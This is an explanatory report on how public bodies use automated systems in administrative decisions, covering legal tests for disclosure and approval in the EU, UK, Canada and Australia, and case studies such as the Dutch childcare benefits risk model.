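# Disclosure and approval of the role of automated systems in public administrative decisions

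## Administrative decisions and why the system's part in them must be stated

An administrative decision is a decision that a public body makes under legal powers and that affects a person's rights, benefits or interests. Examples include awarding a pension, refusing someone entry at a border, licensing a medicine and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. Public bodies have used computers for this work since the 1960s, at first to store records and print letters, later to calculate entitlements, and now also to summarise files, score applicants for risk and issue decisions. An automated system is any software, from fixed rules to generative AI, that makes or contributes to an administrative decision. In several countries, a public body that uses such a system must tell people so, and for some uses it must first get permission. Neither duty means much unless the body also states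 what the system does in the decision. The laws that protect citizens apply to the person who decides, but software can do much of the deciding while decisions are still issued in that person's name.

Canada has one of the more exact definitions of an administrative decision. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, an authorised official must make the decision, the power to make it must come from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and the outcome must affect "legal rights, privileges or interests". This excludes research and programme evaluation. The Government of Canada's accompanying *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also excludes software that merely applies a clear statutory criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. But it includes software used at any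 point in the process, even if the software only summarises a client's file for the officer who decides.

### A benefit claim from form to appeal

A woman in Britain who loses her job might claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Software affects her claim from the start, because she applies through an online form that fixes which facts she can give and where. An article in Counsel, the magazine of the Bar of England and Wales, describes several tools the department then uses to check claims. Data-matching systems compare the department's records with those of other agencies and highlight discrepancies. If she asks for an advance because her first payment is weeks away, a machine-learning tool called the Advances Model scores her for fraud risk, and staff review requests that score above a threshold.

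Next someone has to assess the claim. Some questions are arithmetic, such as how much she earned last month, and others call for judgement, such as whether she and the man at the same address live as a couple. Software can do the sums, summarise her papers for the official and recommend whether to approve or refuse the claim. An official or the computer then makes the decision, and a program usually assembles the letter. Scoring can continue after the award. The DWP gives a risk score to everyone who receives housing benefit, an older payment towards rent, and sends local authorities a list of people to review.

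If the DWP turns her down, she can ask it to look again and then appeal to an independent tribunal. Software may summarise the file here too. In a heavily automated scheme, though, the appeal may be the first time a person reads her case.

### What the law protects

Statutes give powers to someone, and in British benefits law that is the Secretary of State, under whose authority officials act. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 also allows a decision to come from "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Under that wording, an officer is responsible for the computer, which holds no power of its own. Australian drafting practice is similar. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that want new federal legislation, a system that itself makes a decision needs express authority in the statute,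 which must also nominate a person, by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered what happens when an official never turns his mind to the matter. Mr Pintarich's accountant had asked the tax office to waive about $335,000 in interest. An official entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter whose natural reading was that the office would accept $839,115.43 in full settlement, interest included. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid, but the office later maintained that it had never decided to waive the interest, and it refused nearly all of his request.

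Two of the three judges sided with the office. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that, for the majority, a valid decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Justice Kerr dissented, holding that a person can make a decision without any explicit mental engagement and that nothing should have put the taxpayer on notice that no decision lay behind the letter. The majority's test keeps the power to decide with people, but it lets an agency disown its own correspondence. It also leaves the legal status of decisions issued by a computer alone uncertain where no statute provides for them.

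Many powers leave the official a choice, which lawyers call discretion, and whoever is given discretion must actually use it. A licensing officer who has to judge whether an applicant is a fit and proper person may take advice and follow a policy, but may not hand the choice to someone else or settle every case in advance by a rigid rule. Settling cases this way is known as fettering discretion, and software makes it easy to do. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns that Australian parliamentary committees look for fettering when they examine bills, asking whether a system would end up "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria".

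An aged-care tool has made this a political issue in Australia. Human assessors collect data about an older person, the Integrated Assessment Tool classifies the person's level of funding, and the assessors cannot override the result, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026. By then, the responsible department had received 834 requests for internal review since the tool became mandatory in November 2025. That number proves little by itself, because people also request reviews of human assessments. The lack of an override is more serious, because an assessor who disagrees with the result but cannot change it is not exercising judgement. The Senate had passed a bill to make the tool support professional judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house had not. By contrast, a 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme would let computer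 systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion.

The claimant also needs to know why the official reached the decision. The duty to give reasons varies between fields of law, but in British benefits law she can get a written explanation of any decision that carries a right of appeal. The explanation lets her check whether the official got a fact wrong, and having to give one means the official must have reasons for the decision. Suppose a risk score led the official to ask for more papers and then to disbelieve them. An explanation that mentioned only the papers would be true but would omit the score's influence, which is what she would most want to challenge.

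Finally, someone else can review the decision. A tribunal can usually replace it with a better one, while a court on judicial review asks whether the public body acted lawfully. In England, this includes asking whether the decision-maker took reasonable steps to find out what he needed to know, a duty named after the *Tameside* case. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an official who relies on an AI recommendation must look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and that the depth of the inquiry should depend on the degree of reliance. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests that courts should review decisions more closely where AI threatens important interests, while Huq thinks the existing test of rationality is sufficient. Under either approach, the court needs to know what the system contributed to the decision.

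Since 5 February 2026, UK data protection law has given people safeguards, including human intervention and a right to contest, when a significant decision about them is based solely on automated processing. Huq points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. The public body's account of the system's part in a decision therefore determines, at least initially, which rights the claimant can invoke.

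### From deciding cases to designing systems

These principles developed when individual officials decided cases from files. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats and argued that their daily choices amounted to making policy. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how these officials disappeared from two areas of Dutch government.

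Student grants are one example. The officials who awarded them used to know most of their students and had enormous leeway. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education. In the mid-1960s the office brought in computers to store data and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, because printed letters needed fixed categories of decision, and those categories needed fixed information. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. From 1986 the computer decided without any input from officials, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

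Speeding fines changed faster. In 1990 the Netherlands moved them from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large information system, so a camera's record could become a fine without human intervention. A public prosecutor had been able to reduce the fine if a driver showed that a traffic sign was missing, but the law no longer permitted this.

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish screen-level bureaucracies, where officials work through the computer, from system-level bureaucracies, which handle routine cases without officials. In a system-level bureaucracy, the designers hold the discretion, because they must decide what a vague term means before they can write it into a program. The student grants system, for instance, applied an interpretation of the travel expense rules that the administrative court rejected. A misinterpretation written into a program affects everyone's case, not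 just those handled by one official. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) observes that a frontline official could soften a rule in a single case, whereas softening an encoded rule requires redesigning the system.

Automation brought real gains. It kept officials' incidental observations, such as whether an applicant came by car, from influencing decisions. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. The same research found most of the errors where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily, which counts against treating human involvement somewhere in the process as a sufficient safeguard.

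Eighteen years later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found the change well advanced. Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Officials handled the rest, but software largely chose which cases they received. In both schemes, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the old programs that contained them. Formal authority remained with ministers and senior managers, who had to adopt each new application. But at the agency that collects fines, a small group of developers without formal authority steered much of what the agency built.

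Some research disputes that discretion moves at all. Zouridis and colleagues report a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in system-level bureaucracies keep room for interpretation and that the technology conceals it. *Voorbij de system-level bureaucratie* (2024) argues that the system-level picture is itself out of date, because shared data and machine learning have produced a "data-bureaucracy" in which a "coding elite" makes trade-offs between public values beyond political scrutiny. The case studies come from large Dutch agencies that process routine cases under detailed rules, so they are a poor guide to schools or courts but a good one to benefits and taxes. An organisation chart will not show who exercises discretion there, whether it has moved or is only hidden.

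### The system, its use and its role

An accurate statement about software can still mislead. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) recorded the Department for Work and Pensions' position that it did not make automated decisions. The department said that it automated "rules-based processing steps" and that the decisions remained with the Secretary of State. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, found that automation was nonetheless leading to significant errors in decisions in many cases. These accounts can both be true, because if a processing step produces a wrong figure and an official adopts it, the step has effectively decided the case.

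Much of the trouble comes from describing a system or its use without stating its role. The system is the software, such as a set of rules or a trained model. Its use is the task that a public body gives it in a particular programme and for particular people. Its role is what its output does in the decision, which may be to assist, advise, prioritise, set thresholds or determine the outcome. For example, the Advances Model is a machine-learning tool trained on past fraudulent claims. Its use is to screen new requests for advances, and its role, according to Counsel, is to pick out requests for staff to review.

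The DWP could change the model's use by applying it to another benefit. It could also change the model's role, without changing the model or its use, by starting to refuse every request above a certain score. A public entry reading "machine learning for fraud detection" would then be just as accurate as before. The role can also change without any instruction. If staff came to refuse nearly everyone the model flagged, its actual role, meaning its influence on outcomes in practice, would be larger than the role the department states.

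### Disclosure and approval

Disclosure means that a public body tells the public, or the person concerned, that it uses a system and what the system does. Approval means that a law, an official or a board allows the body to use the system in a given role. Under Canada's directive, they are separate requirements. The text in force in April 2024 graded systems from level I to level IV by the impact of the decision. Departments had to notify clients from level II, but they needed specific approval to operate a system only from level III. Level III required approval from the department's most senior official, and level IV required approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

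Australia is the reverse case, in which Parliament authorised agencies to automate decisions but the public could hardly find out how they used that authority. For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions and found that only 17% disclosed doing so. People who do not know that a system took part in their case can complain that the outcome was wrong, but they cannot ask whether the system worked properly.

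Approval can also be so broad that it does little to settle which decisions a computer should make. The British Act of 1998 lets a computer make "any decision, determination or assessment" under a long list of benefit statutes. The same wording covers adding up earnings and judging whether two people are a couple. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had nine automated welfare tools on its own register in September 2025 and classed six as low in transparency and three as medium.

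Disclosure without approval leaves claimants to find and contest faults, when an approving body could have examined the system before it scored anyone. A claimant who learns that a model scored her cannot take her claim to another department, and publishing an unlawful use does not make it lawful. Some disclosures also tell people very little. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that the DWP had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, which had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours. Those figures do not show which automations copied data between screens and which affected an award.

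Dutch ministers and managers approved the changes that Bovens and Zouridis describe, but only piecemeal, through individual amendments and computer budgets. There was never an explicit debate about whether the whole transformation was desirable, and Bovens and Zouridis call the process "insidious". They proposed that the policy choices involved in turning new rules into software be reviewed before the rules took effect, and that agencies publish their decision trees online.

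## Five roles: assisting, advising, prioritising, setting thresholds and determining

*Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed agencies and councils in New South Wales and counted any system that makes a final decision, recommends one, guides an official through the steps, offers commentary during the process, makes a preliminary assessment or automates part of the fact-finding. Canada's guide to its directive has a similar list. Such lists cover a wide range of systems, but their entries overlap. A preliminary assessment can amount to a recommendation, and software that guides an official through a case, as the eCAT tool does for disability examiners in the United States, may also influence the decision. The New South Wales list has no separate entry for software that chooses which cases officials look at, although the report mentions that triage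 can affect people before anyone makes a decision.

### What separates one role from the next

A system assists when it finds, arranges or calculates material for an official and leaves her to work out the outcome. Examples are programs that collect a claimant's payslips in one table or summarise a medical file. A system advises when its output names an outcome for the case, such as "refuse", and the official is free to reject it.

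A tool only advises if officials are really free to depart from its output. Many countries score unemployed people for their risk of staying out of work, and the score places each person in a band that affects the help they get. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, report that caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia keep ultimate control and use the tool as an aid, while Australian caseworkers have little scope to override the band. So the same kind of tool advises in Slovenia and comes close to determining the band in Australia. A health professional can reassess an Australian jobseeker, but only in certain circumstances, such as a significant change in the person's situation. This narrow exception does little to make the score advisory.

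A system prioritises when it puts cases in order, so that officials reach some before others. Advice goes to an official who is already considering a case, whereas a ranking affects when, or whether, an official considers it. A case's place also depends on the other cases, so the same case might come 50th in a quiet month and 500th in a busy one.

A system sets thresholds when it uses a score or value to divide cases into groups that the public body treats differently. It compares each case with a fixed number, not with other cases. A manager may choose the number, or the software may derive it from past cases. A person still has to decide the cases on at least one side of the threshold.

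A system has a determining role when its output becomes the outcome and no official has formed a view of the case. Revenue NSW, which collects debts for the state of New South Wales, used a system in this way to issue garnishee orders, which take money directly from a person's bank account. Weatherall and colleagues report that it issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and, with automation, more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. Senior counsel advised that the system operated unlawfully from early 2016 to March 2019, because no authorised person went through the reasoning that an order requires. Revenue NSW then added a person to the process, but doubt remained about whether this was enough. The doubt seems reasonable, because a person who releases orders without considering them exercises no judgement.

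### One score put to five uses

Suppose a benefits department receives 10,000 claims a month and has enough officers to examine 1,000. It pays the rest as claimed. A model gives every claim a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that it contains an error. This month, 1,000 claims score 70 or more, and another 800 score from 60 to 69. One man's claim scores 65 and ranks 1,400th.

| Role | What the department does with the score | Claims that officers examine | The man who scores 65 | The same man if 60 replaces 70 |
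|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assists | Shows it on the file | 1,000, drawn by lot | One chance in ten of an examination | No change |
| Advises | Shows "refuse" at 70 or more, "pay" below | 1,000, drawn by lot | One chance in ten, with advice to pay | One chance in ten, with advice to refuse |
| Prioritises | Sorts the claims, highest first | The top 1,000 | Payment without examination | No change |
| Sets thresholds | Sends claims at 70 or more to officers | All 1,000 at or above 70 | Payment without examination | Payment stops until an officer examines the claim |
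| Determines | Refuses at 70 or more, pays below | None | Automatic payment | Automatic refusal |

If the department selects claims at random, its officers see only about 100 of the 1,000 riskiest, whereas they see all 1,000 if it uses a ranking or a cut-off. The argument for selecting by risk is that officers spend their time where errors are more likely.

The ranking and the cut-off select the same claims this month, but they will select different numbers if 1,300 claims score 70 or more next month. Officers who work down a ranking will still examine 1,000, and the department will pay the other 300 without examining them. With a cut-off, the department has committed to examining all 1,300 and will fall behind.

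Automatic refusal removes both the backlog and the officers' examination of claims. Suppose officers would have found errors in 600 of the 1,000 claims scoring 70 or above. The system refuses all 1,000, including the 400 correct ones, and no official considers those 400 unless the claimants object.

### Lowering the cut-off

Now the department lowers the cut-off from 70 to 60, and the number of claims selected rises from 1,000 to 1,800. The model and every claim's score stay the same, so an audit of how well the scores predict errors would give the same result before and after the change.

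The policy is different, though, because a cut-off reflects how many people with correct claims the department is willing to delay to find one incorrect claim. Suppose 240 of the additional 800 claims contain errors. The other 560 claims are correct, but the people who made them now wait for their money. Officers can still examine only 1,000 claims a month, so either 800 go into a backlog or each claim gets little more than half the time it used to. If the system refuses claims automatically, staffing doesn't limit how many it can refuse, and refusals of correct claims rise from 400 to 960.

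The department would probably have needed a minister's agreement to make this change through the benefit rules, but here someone can make it by editing one number. A retrained model can also select more people with the same cut-off if it gives higher scores across the board.

### Levels of automation

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale describing how people and computers divide work. At the lowest level, a person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves or, one level higher, unless the person vetoes it in time. At the highest, the computer acts regardless of the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision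 and carrying it out, so a system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another.

Assisting, advising and determining fit this model well. Assisting automates the acquisition and analysis of information. Advising automates choosing a decision to a moderate degree, and determining automates both choosing it and carrying it out to a high degree.

Prioritising and setting thresholds fit the model less well, because it describes how a person and a computer share a task, while a ranking or a cut-off affects which tasks reach the person. An officer may examine one of the top 1,000 claims entirely by hand, which is the lowest level of automation for selecting a decision. The computer pays the other 9,000 without an officer looking at them, which is close to the highest level. An average of the two levels would not accurately describe any of the claims.

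The 2000 model is still useful for its warning that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. Officers who work from a ranking instead of drawing claims at random no longer see an ordinary mix. In this example, six in ten of the claims they see are wrong, and they may come to expect an error in every file.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the department uses generative AI to summarise a claimant's 60-page file in one page. The file contains a landlord's letter showing that she moved out of her former partner's flat in March, but the summary omits it. The officer reads only the summary, concludes that the two still live as a couple and refuses the claim.

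The system assisted, because it proposed no outcome, but its omission of the letter settled the case. Weatherall and colleagues argue more generally that decision support can close off options for the person deciding. The summary was still not a determination, because the officer formed a view, and she could have missed the letter on her own. The definitions describe the kind of contribution a system makes and are a poor guide to how much damage it can do. For a summary, a department would also have to state whether officers read the underlying file.

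A system that ranks a long queue is harder to classify. In the example, officers never reach the claim in 1,400th place. The department can truthfully say that its system prioritises, but the outcome of that claim is determined by its ranking together with the rule for unexamined claims. Here the rule is to pay. If the rule had been to hold payment until an officer was free, the claim would in effect have been refused without anyone deciding to refuse it. The system therefore prioritises the cases that officials eventually reach and determines the ones they never reach. Nobody chose the cut-off between the two, which depends on staffing. The share of cases that no official ever opens is needed to tell whether the system is delaying cases or determining them.

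Some public bodies let a computer approve claims but leave every refusal to a person. This role is larger than it sounds. With the cut-off of 70, the system already determines 9,000 payments and sends 1,000 claims to officers, who know that each one failed to get automatic approval. Approval can also hurt the person who receives it. Dutch childcare benefit, for example, is an advance that the state pays before it has checked the application, so a wrong approval leaves the recipient in debt.

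### The Dutch childcare benefits risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency, Toeslagen, ran a risk model every month on applications for childcare and rent benefit. The model is notorious for its part in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the agency wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large sums back. Formally, it only estimated the risk that an application contained an error, and officials decided whether the applicant was entitled to the money.

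The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described how the model worked in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020). The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, adds that the average score was 0.05 and that more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The model also derived its own thresholds. For example, if applications were incorrect more often when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home, it used that distance as a threshold.

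Official accounts differ on how the agency chose cases from the scores. An employee told the data protection authority that officers received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The agency wrote elsewhere that officers in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that. According to the letter to parliament, the number depended on how many staff were available. It cannot have been 100 throughout, because later figures show about 26,000 childcare applications over 80 months, or about 325 a month. The agency seems to have combined a threshold with a ranking, and gone as far down the ranking as staffing allowed.

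Selection affected people before any official had found an error. The agency held back the decision, so new applicants waited one month, and sometimes several, for their first payment. People already receiving benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested. The ministry acknowledged that the delay could cause financial difficulty. The officers handling the cases saw neither the score nor the reason for selection. The agency could wrongly cut the benefit if an applicant did not send requested documents, or if the agency failed to record them properly. Until the end of 2019, officials also applied the law so strictly that they could stop and reclaim childcare benefit because a parent had left a small part of her own contribution unpaid.

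The best figures on what followed come from the agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model selected almost 93,000 applications, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them. The remaining applications, roughly 28,000 to 37,000, were checked but led to no cut. The cuts may show that the model was good at finding errors, or that strict rules turned small mistakes into large losses. The study did not reassess whether individual decisions were right.

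The study compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 that the agency had selected in other ways, and found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly. Officials did telephone people in 140 of the model's files, against 83 of the others. The rent benefit comparison turned out to be unsuitable, which weakens that half of the result. A larger limitation is that everyone in the comparison had been selected in some way. If the check itself was harsh, the model could have harmed people by sending them to it, even though officials treated them no worse than others who were checked. To measure that harm, the study would have needed similar applicants whom nobody had selected.

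Once an applicant had been selected, officials could also mark them for special handling, which sent any later application or change from that person straight to a manual check. Officials marked applicants in 233 of 600 childcare files from the model, compared with 186 of 600 in the comparison group.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) reports that officials manually checked about 79,000 people selected by the model between 2014 and 2019, and that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. People on low incomes receive higher benefits, which may explain part of the pattern, but one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found the use of this indicator for childcare benefit unlawful and discriminatory, at least from March 2016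 to October 2018, and the minister accepted the finding. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority fined the minister €2.75 million for this and two other violations. It classed the selection as profiling even though officials made the decisions that followed.

This does not make the model the cause of the whole scandal. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected, about 5,500 are also officially recognised victims. But other parts of the agency also used its score. According to the 2022 letter, Toeslagen added the score to the assessments of a team that screened reports of suspected abuse, and used it to choose addresses for joint inspection projects with other bodies.

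The same score therefore had several roles. It ranked applications for the monthly check, informed the screening team and helped select addresses for inspection. Applications that the model did not select could become formal decisions without an official reading them. "Officials decide on entitlement" was accurate for the cases that officials examined, but a full statement of the model's role would have needed a separate entry for each use and another for the applicants whose files no official read.

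## Legal tests for when a system counts as part of the decision

Most rules on automated decisions apply only once a system contributes enough to a decision, and lawmakers have set very different thresholds. The EU's strictest rule covers decisions in which no person has a real say, while Canada's rules apply even if a system only shows an officer a summary. A department therefore has to check the legal definition before it can tell whether it must disclose a system, seek approval for it or stop using it.

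The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) includes an invented case that helps compare the definitions. The National Aged-Care Insurance Agency (NACIA) decides whether older people qualify for aged-care support. Its staff use a generative AI chatbot, GPTea, which summarises each applicant's profile and recommends whether to find them eligible. Staff always make the final decision, so GPTea formally assists and advises but never determines eligibility.

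### "Solely" automated decisions

The oldest of these tests comes from France. Article 2 of its data protection act of 6 January 1978 covered decisions that assess a person's behaviour. A court could not base such a decision on an automated profile at all. For an administrative or private decision, the profile could not be the only basis (*seul fondement*), so officials could use one if they also relied on something else.

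The EU adopted the idea in its 1995 data protection directive and kept it in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example their health or finances. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the last exception, because someone who depends on a benefit is seldom free to refuse consent.

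The EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would have let a public body avoid the rule by having an official press a button. Under their guidelines, finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines left a gap for cases where one organisation produces a score and another decides.

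The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied information to lenders. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost always.

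The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation because it had not taken the decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had worked out the score. The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

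After this judgment, who signs a decision matters less than what the signatory does with the score. But the court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". If NACIA's staff followed GPTea in 99 files out of 100, the case would resemble SCHUFA's. If they followed it in 70, it is unclear whether the same reasoning would apply. A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence by itself, because careful staff would usually agree with an accurate system. How staff respond when the system is wrong would be better evidence.

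The EU is revising the GDPR but has so far left the word "solely" unchanged. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, described the proposal as a move away from a general ban. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, reported that the Council's first draft dropped the rewrite. A later compromise, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept a prohibition with limited exemptions and clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

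Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members settle their own position. The 2018 text remains law until the two agree. The clarification about contracts would in any case do little for public bodies that decide on benefits under statute.

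### The Austrian employment service

Austrian courts have had to apply the reasoning in SCHUFA to a system used within a single public body. The public employment service, the AMS, built a system that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as their age, sex, education and work history. People with at least a 66% chance of three months' work in the next seven months go into the top group. Those with less than a 25% chance of six months' work in the next two years go into the bottom group, and everyone else goes into the middle. The AMS wanted to concentrate costly support, such as training, on the middle group. Caseworkers could move a person to another group.

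In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021. The authority found no adequate legal basis for it and doubted that caseworkers would depart from the computer's result in practice. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, partly because the AMS's instructions left the final decision to caseworkers.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set this ruling aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. It accepted that the law on the employment service gave the AMS a basis for processing the data, but it sent the case back because the lower court had not established how far the calculated chances would guide caseworkers in practice. If caseworkers drew strongly on them, the calculation would itself be an automated decision and would need authorisation that met the conditions of Article 22.

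How far staff rely on the system was hard to establish because the dispute came before the nationwide launch, so there was little practice to examine. Before a launch, a court can read the instructions to staff but can only predict their reliance on the system. The ruling still makes it risky for a public body to rest its case on an instruction that staff have the last word. NACIA's statement that its staff "always have oversight" is this kind of claim.

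### Decisions taken in several stages

Article 22 refers to "a decision", which suggests that each case has only one. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, 2021) uses stylised examples to identify five problems with applying this wording to processes with several stages, some automated and some manual. The benefits department described earlier uses such a process. It receives 10,000 claims a month, sends the 1,000 with the highest risk scores to officers and pays the rest automatically.

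The scheme as a whole has plenty of human involvement because officers examine some claims thoroughly, but there is none for 9,000 claimants. Binns and Veale point out this kind of selective automation, in which a process can be solely automated for some people and not for others.

It is also unclear whether the decision is the score, the comparison with the cut-off or the final award, and whether a step's significance depends on its potential effects on people or its actual effect on each person. Being scored has little effect on a claimant who is then paid on time, but a large effect on one who waits two months for an officer. If only actual effects count, the department cannot tell in advance who has rights under Article 22, but if potential effects count, everyone with a score has those rights, including thousands of people who were not adversely affected.

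An early automated stage can close off outcomes before a person is involved. However well an official chooses ten grant recipients from a shortlist of 20, that judgement does not help the 200 applicants whom software had already removed. Binns and Veale warn that concentrating on the final step draws attention away from earlier steps that matter more.

SCHUFA resolved part of this two years later by allowing an upstream score to be the decision. It fits triage less well. In SCHUFA, somebody acted on each score, whereas an official who never opens a file does not draw on its score. The department could be said to draw on the score by having a rule for unopened files, which would bring the automatic payments under Article 22, but the Court of Justice had no such facts before it. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could develop clear and consistent interpretations for many realistic processes.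 The Austrian case gives them some support, because it still depended on facts about reliance more than three years after the ban.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 and then replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. It also lets ministers specify by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Under this unusual power, a minister could in principle declare a type of review meaningful without any evidence of what the reviewers do.

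The consequences of failing the test also differ between the EU and the UK. In the EU, a public body may make solely automated decisions only if one of the exceptions applies. In the UK, it may generally make them if it provides safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. Those limits matter for NACIA because its files would contain many health records.

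The British and EU tests will usually give the same answer, but they can differ because the British wording focuses on the quality of an officer's review, while the EU judgment in SCHUFA focuses on the weight the officer gives the output. For example, a NACIA officer might have an hour for each file, full authority and a good knowledge of aged care, and still adopt GPTea's recommendation almost every time. Her involvement looks meaningful by any ordinary standard, but under SCHUFA a court could find that she draws strongly on the recommendation.

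### Tests that include support for officials

Canada avoids these difficulties by setting a very low threshold. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, the federal directive covers a system that "makes or supports decisions at any point in the decision-making process". A decision is fully automated when the system makes it alone. It is partially automated when the system gives an officer information, makes an assessment that influences the officer, or makes one of several decisions leading to the final one. The directive covers both kinds, so nobody has to measure how much the officer relied on the output.

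A system counts as part of the decision if it assists or replaces human judgement. Sorting applications by complexity is in scope if a machine defined the criteria, but sorting them by age and province under rules in legislation is not. A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers counts, while one that directs clients to government websites does not. Software that only presents an officer with matched data from several sources also counts. Even a simple rules-based program is in scope if people drew on their experience and discretion to write its rules. Checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field is out of scope because it is clerical work.

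Excluding clerical work is reasonable for most forms, but it depends on the fields being neutral. A form that requires a fixed address can stop a homeless applicant before anyone exercises judgement about her claim.

The directive covers fewer systems than its test suggests. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which runs the tax system. Systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Research projects are also exempt, but the directive covers a pilot once its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

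From 10 December 2026, Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9 require federal agencies, and most businesses with a turnover above $3 million, to describe certain computer programs in their privacy policies. The duty applies when they have arranged for a program to make a decision, or to "do a thing that is substantially and directly related to making" one. The program must use personal information about a person, and it must be reasonable to expect the decision to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

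"Arranged for" means an agency cannot avoid the duty by leaving the software to a contractor. The OAIC's *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* illustrates this with a tax authority that uses another company's program to approve or reject refunds. The tax authority has the duty because the program decides on its behalf.

Principle 1.9 extends "decision" to include refusing or failing to decide, and decisions that benefit the person. It could therefore cover a ranking that leaves some claims untouched, because failing to decide is a decision. It could also cover a program that only approves claims and passes doubtful ones to staff, because approvals benefit the person. A test limited to "solely" automated decisions handles both situations badly.

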